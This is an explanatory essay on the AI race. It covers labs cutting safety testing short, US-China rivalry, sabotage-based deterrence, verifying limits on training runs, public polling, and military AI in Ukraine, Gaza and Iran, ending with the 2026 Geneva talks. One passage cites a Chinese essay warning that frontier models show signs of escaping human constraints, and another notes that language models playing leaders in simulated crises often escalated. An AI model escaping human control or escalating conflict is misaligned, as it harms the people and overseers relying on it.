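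Surprise launches by rivals would especially help researchers study why companies cut testing short, because such launches suddenly increase competition but leave a company's finances and its opinion of its own model mostly unchanged. Suppose a laboratory plans 30 days of testing for every model. If it completes an average of 28 days in quiet periods but only 17 after a rival's surprise launch, its finances and its opinion of the model probably don't explain the difference. If it completes 17 days in both cases, competition probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

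None of the evidence above provides this comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote their frameworks while their rivals, investors and own views of the risk were changing. METR studied Anthropic only during a period when the company had close competitors. To make the comparison, researchers would need each model's planned and actual test dates, a list of the tests dropped, and the reasons staff recorded at the time. METR's six evaluators inside Anthropic could collect these records, but they would need the same records from at least one rival to find out whether Anthropic is typical.

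## What the rivalry between the United States and China shows

American AI executives usually mention China when they explain why they can't slow down much. Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Whether competition from China is a good reason depends on whether China is racing, how far behind it is, and what each government would do if the other held back.

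### Is there a race?

The American government openly says it is racing. It called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and a year later President Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins "is probably going to win, period". Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes the remark with alarm in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

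China's aims are just as ambitious, but they amount to a somewhat different contest. In 2017 its government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology. It sets targets of over 70% adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, which a country could meet without being the first to build the technology.

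Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. In early December, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 28%.

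China did not fall that far behind in two months. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. When a test is easy, the best models all score near the top and look equally good. Qi thinks the harder tests revealed a difference that the old ones had hidden, and also suspects that American companies are pulling away because they use AI to improve their AI. Either way, a percentage gap on one test is a poor measure of how many months ahead a country is.

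Qi's figures also show that the ten highest-ranked models all come from American companies. An American laboratory's closest rivals are therefore other American laboratories, so a law that slowed them all equally would relieve much of the pressure on them.

US limits on Chinese access to advanced chips are good evidence that Washington believes it is in an AI race with China. They are better evidence than slogans because American firms lose sales through them. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November the United States also restricted rented computing. Data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced American chips for "significant" work on behalf of Chinese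 companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The two countries also disagree over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

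### A story that helps to make itself true

Some critics think that talk of an AI race helps create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes each side feel insecure and makes dialogue look naive. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was rushing to build superintelligence.

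The best historical support for this worry is the missile gap, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used to show the danger of secrecy. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the Soviet Union's supposed lead in intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was too high. But the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to start an arms race that continued after the belief was disproved. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more intercontinental missiles than the Americans had.

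The comparison with AI is imperfect. Anyone can test the models that companies sell, so a mistake as large as the one about missiles would be hard to sustain. But laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and a government that can't see its rival's models will have to guess how capable they are. Another difference is that Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, whereas today they know they are ahead and fear losing the lead.

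The United States and China are clearly rivals in chips, models and influence. There is much less evidence that both governments are racing to build superintelligence, and most of it comes from the American side.

### Can the leader afford to be careful?

The space race partly supports the objection that racing leaves no time for safety. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a test, and in April a Soviet cosmonaut died when his new Soyuz spacecraft crashed. Both programmes had been rushing. But both then paused crewed flights at the height of the race, the Americans for 20 months and the Soviets for 18, and the Americans still reached the Moon first.

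States in a race can stop, at least after a failure that kills people in public and has an obvious cause. A hidden flaw in an AI model that behaves well in every test gives no one a similar reason to stop.

The opposite argument is that a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety, so the more careful side should try to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that with a lead of two years rather than two months, the United States could use part of that time to make superintelligence safe. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety also rises with its lead when capabilities are public.

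In the model, however, the leader always uses its lead to improve safety, and real leaders may not. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the government thinks the lead must never shrink, it will not use a bigger lead to improve safety.

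Hurrying to build a lead also uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide. Chip controls avoid this problem because they slow China without making American laboratories rush, and they are probably the best case for the argument. But they also encourage China to make its own chips and give it another reason to see the United States as hostile, and in most of the race models more hostility means less safety.

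The argument also doesn't settle which side is the careful one, and each government naturally thinks that it is.

A third argument is that restraint by one side hands the lead to the other. How much of the lead is lost depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In a hypothetical example, the leader is eight months ahead and pauses for three. A rival that works independently would cut the lead to five months. A rival that gets half its progress from copying the leader's new models, a practice known as distillation, would advance by only a month and a half, leaving a lead of six and a half months. American officials' claim that China depends on distillation therefore implies that a pause would shrink the lead by less than people fear.

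Opponents of an informal pause can point to nuclear testing. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it had evidently prepared during the pause.

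The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from this, and it and the United States signed a nuclear testing treaty less than two years later. Losing a lead in AI could matter more. AI now speeds up AI research, so a company that falls three months behind may fall further behind.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage will deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. If one state seemed close to a superintelligence that only it would control, its rivals would see a threat to their survival. They could spy on the project, then escalate to covertly corrupting its training runs, attacking its power supply and finally bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual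 Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. In the AI race, a state would have to strike first, because it judged that its rival was getting too close. Laboratories improve their models a little every month, and no single step obviously shows that a rival has begun to race ahead. A government may therefore wait too long for certainty, or attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion.

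Sabotage also has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. AI may be even harder to set back, because a laboratory can keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere.

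In quite a few of the war games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, runners-up attacked the leader. Players evidently found sabotage attractive, as the theory predicts, but each attack also meant that the threat of sabotage had failed to deter the leader.

The theory may still describe the danger well. If leaders believe it, they have a reason to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections as well as threats. But states that fear sabotage also have a reason to hide and disperse their computers, which would make inspections much harder.

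### What Cold War bargains can teach

Greminger argues that shared danger makes limited cooperation rational despite the race. Neither country wants an AI to help terrorists or escape everyone's control, and states with opposed world views have cooperated against ozone loss, disease and the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is less hopeful. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

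The Cold War offers examples of cooperation that worked, partly worked and failed.

During the Cold War, agreements about accidents worked best. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed rules to stop their warships from harassing each other. None of this required either side to give up a weapon or trust the other's intentions. Much of it could carry over to AI. The main difference is that an AI incident is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, so governments would first have to agree on what counts as one.

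The 1963 nuclear test ban was a partial success. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and allowed underground tests to continue. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but weapons development continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement that covered only the work rivals can detect might fail in the same way, because developers could shift to work that is harder to detect.

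The treaty against biological weapons shows how long a state can cheat when nobody inspects it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned how large the programme was only after a scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to it in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

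A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory from the outside, and it needs little electricity. Small AI experiments are also easy to hide, but the largest training runs are not, so the Soviet case is a weaker argument against limiting those runs.

### Three summits and an alert system

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Specialists who discussed the first meeting in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the newly announced channels were.

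The two governments went further at the Washington summit, where they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out that the leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement.

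The channel resembles the Cold War promises about accidents, but the details are missing. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would also work only if both sides answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

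Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported. Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that this applied to "any military decisions" and at another that it applied to major operations, which would leave out many decisions. At the meeting, Trump had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi had called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

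The participants in the talks have changed too. Diplomats dominated Xi's earlier meetings with Joe Biden, whereas trade officials and company executives were prominent in May and September, according to Lora Saalman and Fei Su's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. These officials and executives can make concrete deals, but they also handle the disputes over chips, so either side could easily start trading safety promises for export licences.

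The same US offices already handle both cooperation and competition with China. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the November rule on rented computing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

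A few days before the meeting, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presented the declaration as a response to competition with China. According to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), the declaration covers areas including software, materials, energy and ports, but does not mention China or list forbidden suppliers.

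China took the declaration as hostile anyway. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" and accused it of blockading the supply chain. This is how a security dilemma works, in which one side sees a threat whatever the other intended. Singapore signed the declaration, yet within days the new American rule required additional chip licences for five countries, including Singapore, because of the risk that chips would end up in China.

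Two other texts of 2026 show concern about the danger rather than agreement between the rivals. On 16 July, Nobel laureates and others signed the Rome Declaration on the city's Capitoline Hill, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. Adibuah (2026), in *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, quoted them as wanting to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". Bartonitschek, in *Rom*, reported that they asked for binding rules on AI and for humans to make all decisions about war and nuclear weapons. The roughly 200 laureates, experts, former heads of state and clergy who adopted the text, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*, could not commit any current government to anything.

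The second text matters more as evidence about China. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy and may have been written partly for foreign readers, but it fits poorly with the view that China's leaders ignore the danger and would exploit any American pause.

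The year's events support the modest form of the argument from shared danger. The two governments agreed to talk, warn each other and keep humans involved, which required little of either, but they agreed to nothing that would have slowed either of them down.

### What a rival could check

A slowdown would need much more than an alert system, because each side would want proof that the other had really slowed. How hard this is to prove depends on the amount of computing involved. A chip of the kind companies used in 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy about 290,000 such chips for 100 days and draw around 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. An experiment a thousand times smaller would need 290 chips and less than half a megawatt, and would fit in an ordinary building.

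Satellites can detect the first but not the second. They also can't show what a large data centre is being used for, since the same chips can train a new model, run agents that do AI research or answer customers' questions.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later take snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the record. A developer that had secretly trained something else would have snapshots it could not explain. But inspectors would have to know where the chips were, and both governments would have to trust the equipment to catch cheating without leaking secrets.

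| What rivals would check | What is possible today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records and export licences | A reliable count of smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power use | Knowledge of what they compute |
| Training runs | Companies' own statements | Snapshots and inspectors that both sides trust |
| Speed of research | METR's access to Anthropic | Anything similar in China, or open to Chinese officials |
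| Capability of models | Tests of released models | Access to unreleased ones |

Even chip counts are imprecise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The upper figure would be enough for the large training run described above.

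The two countries could therefore start limiting the biggest training runs fairly soon, if they wanted to, using satellites and declared data centres to check compliance. They could not yet check a general slowdown of research. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a fair guide to how long working out the remaining checks might take. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but did not settle the verification and ratify it until 1990.

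### Speed or safety in opinion surveys

American polls mostly show that voters do not want an AI race, although politicians sometimes defend racing as what voters want. The wording of the questions matters a good deal. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, asked about the trade-off between speed and safety. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, mentioned foreign rivals; *Time* reported it in July 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed researchers rather than voters.

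| Survey | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | About 1,000 Americans | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or going as fast as possible to be first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and of Republicans for care |
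| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2,778 AI researchers | Which speed of global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |

Gallup's result is more convincing than the other poll's because both of Gallup's options had a drawback. The other poll paired the careful option with protection from terrorists, which few people would oppose. But Gallup did not mention China, so its respondents may have imagined a slowdown that applied to everyone.

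The researchers were almost evenly split. They may know more about the risks than the public does, but their careers benefit from progress. They answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much of their work, and some have probably changed their minds since.

None of these surveys asked whether people would accept slower progress if the other country might not, which is the choice governments face. A pollster could measure how much this matters by asking half of a sample Gallup's question as it stands and the other half the same question with "even if China gets ahead" added to the first option. Pollsters would also need to ask people in China the equivalent question about the United States.

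## Military AI: evidence from the battlefield and the attempt to write rules

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but they did not specify how involved. The degree of human involvement depends on what the software does.

Autonomous weapon systems choose their own targets, so their users probably won't know who or what they will strike, when or where, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Some of these weapons are old. Navies already use automatic defences on ships, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), but there is no known case of a navy using them against people.

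A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action, and a person decides. Most of the military AI that journalists have reported on is decision support, including the systems Israel used in Gaza and those the United States used against Iran.

AI near nuclear command also mostly supports human decisions, but a mistake there could be far worse. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. If he had believed the report, a human would still have been in control, but would have been acting on false information. A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons is worth having, but it doesn't protect leaders from bad warnings.

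### From sensor to strike

Suppose a surveillance drone films a rocket launcher, which will drive away in 15 minutes. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Who acts | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the launcher in the video | Software | 2 seconds | 14:58 |
| Check the video | Analyst | 2 minutes | 12:58 |
| Match the launcher with intercepted radio signals | Software | 10 seconds | 12:48 |
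| Confirm that it is a military target | Targeting officer | 2 minutes | 10:48 |
| Estimate civilian harm and propose a weapon | Software | 30 seconds | 10:18 |
| Approve the attack | Commander, advised by a lawyer | 3 minutes | 7:18 |
| Fly an attack drone to the launcher and lock on | Pilot, who can still turn back | 6 minutes | 1:18 |
| Steer the last 500 metres after jamming cuts the radio link | Software | 20 seconds | 0:58 |

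Before the drone takes off, people spend seven minutes deciding and the software takes only 42 seconds, so faster software would save little time. An army that wants to strike sooner has to shorten the flight or give people less time to decide.

Nobody can call off the attack in the last 20 seconds, even if a family car pulls up beside the launcher. The same is true of an artillery shell. This drone isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because the pilot chose the target. It would become one if the pilot sent it to search a square kilometre and attack any launcher it found. Both versions could use the same camera and chip, so an inspector might not be able to tell them apart without seeing the software.

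### Ukraine, Gaza and the wars of 2026

Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. One reason is that jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten, an advantage few armies would give up while an enemy kept it.

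The evidence that anyone has used fully autonomous weapons against people is much thinner. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack might have happened in Libya, according to NDTV. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones have since struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, but that no army has deployed them widely. At a press conference in Geneva, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm any use, Swissinfo reported. Some use seems likely, but investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a pilot or a program picked the target.

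The best-known account of AI in Gaza is based on interviews in which six intelligence officers leaked details of Lavender, a system that rated how likely individuals were to be militants. The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published it in April 2024. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its analysts examined every target and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

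*US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

| Figure | Kind of source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli software produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, compared with 50 a year before | Official: Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, in an interview | How many of the targets were correct |
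| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people; some reviews took about 20 seconds; about 10% of the markings were wrong | Leaked: anonymous officers, disputed by the army | The army's own audit and the record of each review |
| AI helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours | Journalistic: The Washington Post | What the model contributed, and how many people checked it |
| Navigation software raised drones' hit rate to 70–80% | Think tank, drawing largely on interviews in Ukraine | Records of every launch, including the misses |

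If the leaked figures are right, about 3,700 of the people Lavender marked were not militants. Reviewing all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours, or 26 working days. But the army did not attack everyone on the list, so we can't work out from these figures how many people died because of the software's mistakes.

The Iranian figure is even harder to interpret, because the public doesn't know how many analysts shared the work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred analysts dividing them up would have had more than two hours for each. American planners had also probably studied many of the sites for years.

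Secrecy also makes it hard to explain particular mistakes. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 100 people. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated target data. Outsiders can't tell whether AI passed on the old data, failed to flag it as outdated, or had nothing to do with the strike.

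The available evidence is a biased sample, because officials publicise successes and officers tend to leak when something appals them. The most useful numbers would be how many suggestions reviewers rejected, how long they took, and how often investigators later found they were wrong. As far as we know, no army has published these numbers for any of these wars.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

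Laboratory studies give some idea of what those numbers might be. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it wrongly prompted them to act, about 65% did so, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

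If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and human reviewers approve 65% of those, the army attacks 65 wrong targets. Trained officers may do better than students, but they may also be tired, frightened and short of time.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to war, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, then saw advice from a human or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short training course could therefore make officers worse at reviewing AI advice than no course would.

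Trusting a military computer too much can kill people, and so may trusting it too little. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Their computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but under stress they reported that it was descending towards them. Everyone on board might have survived if the crew had relied more on the computer.

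In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a study for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that human control is often an illusion because reviewers have little time to check many suggestions and can't see how the system reached them. Some of this is fixable. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who recorded their own judgement before seeing a faulty AI's suggestion were more accurate than people who saw the suggestion first. In the launcher example, the analyst would study the video before learning what the software had flagged, which would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

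An army could measure the result the same way as the hospital inspectors, by planting wrong targets among the real suggestions during exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. It could run the test at several speeds to find out how much time reviewers need. A government could publish the rejection rate without revealing any real target.

### The case for autonomy and the case against

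Supporters say autonomous weapons could spare civilians. A drone that can steer through jamming is more likely to hit its target instead of a nearby house. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could also behave better than soldiers, because they don't shoot out of fear or revenge. This is plausible for some weapons, but accurate aim doesn't protect civilians if the army has chosen the wrong building. Precision can also lead an army to attack more often. If each strike kills half as many civilians but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

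The need for speed is a stronger argument for automatic weapons in defence than in attack. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second reaches a ship in 50 seconds, which isn't long enough for the steps in the table. Many supporters of a ban accept automatic defences, as the European Parliament did in 2018. In attack, an army can often wait, though waiting is dangerous when the target is about to fire.

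Critics worry most about accountability. To convict someone of a war crime, a court usually has to prove intent or knowledge. If an autonomous drone kills a farmer, the commander may not have known that it would, and the programmer may have left the company years earlier. Defenders of these weapons answer that a commander who releases a weapon without understanding it is already at fault, and that the state remains responsible either way. They are right about the law, but a court would still need to find out what the weapon did and why. Without records of how the software reached its decision, the farmer's family would struggle to hold either the commander or the state responsible.

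The effect of military AI on escalation is less clear. Two autonomous forces could start shooting at each other before anyone understood why, which is the flash war that Franke described. In simulated crises, language models playing leaders have often escalated, though mostly under rules that rewarded escalation. But machines can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

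The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law, the law of war, is sufficient, while the Red Cross says it does not adequately address specific risks from autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so using a weapon that can't do this among civilians is illegal. Attackers must also take feasible precautions and call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm.

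But lawyers developed these rules for people who judge a particular attack shortly before it happens. The rules don't specify how long a drone may search, how large an area it may cover, or how well it must perform in tests. Two armies could give very different answers and both claim to obey the law. The Red Cross therefore has the better argument about the gap. A treaty could fill it, but armies could also adopt common test standards voluntarily if each trusted its enemies to do the same.

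### Thirteen years in Geneva

States belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and began the following year. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Klare reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that their five-yearly review conference in December 2021 ended without a conclusive agreement. Two years later the states gave a group of experts until 2026 to develop elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and weaker texts.

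Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that by March 2026 the experts' draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because each army would decide what was appropriate in its own context.

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September. According to IANS's summary of the Post's report, American and Russian diplomats, each with about ten legal experts, had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the final day. They removed a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement would have protected the work of the analyst and the targeting officer in the launcher example. They also cut the requirement that weapons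 operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner.

Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, lists further cuts to the text. It no longer mentions explainability and traceability, which would have helped investigators work out what a weapon had done. It also no longer mentions design and development, so it doesn't cover the stage at which an arms race begins. And it now refers only to humanitarian law rather than to all international law, which could leave out the human rights rules that apply to police and border guards.

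The text still says that the law requires human control and judgement, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the group, called the text an important step.

The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with this text. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed to start negotiating and decide later whether the agreement would be legally binding. According to Sing Tao Daily's *128國達成共識 兩年內草擬AI武器監管協議* (2026), China wanted to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and to negotiate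 binding rules only after states had agreed on definitions.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, though it had announced no position. Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty and bases much of the account on what delegates said outside closed meetings.

| When | What the text proposed |
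|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

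Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not given permission to agree to any negotiations. After four in the morning on 21 November, the states agreed by consensus to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, which gave supporters of a treaty the timetable they wanted. The states did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, so opponents could still refuse a treaty.

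Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Sing Tao Daily reported that the conference's president took it as proof that diplomacy could still achieve concrete results in a divided world. The president also said the work would specify which weapons the law of war prohibits and which it regulates, but the states had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from their mandate that same night.

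The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed this on American and Russian opposition. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

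The critics have the stronger case, because António Guterres and the Red Cross asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and states have not even agreed to negotiate one. Still, a two-year deadline is better than the five years the United States wanted, and no state has formally ruled out a treaty. One legal scholar told AFP that the conference had produced a result nobody wanted but everyone could just about accept, and that there might well be no treaty by the end of 2028.

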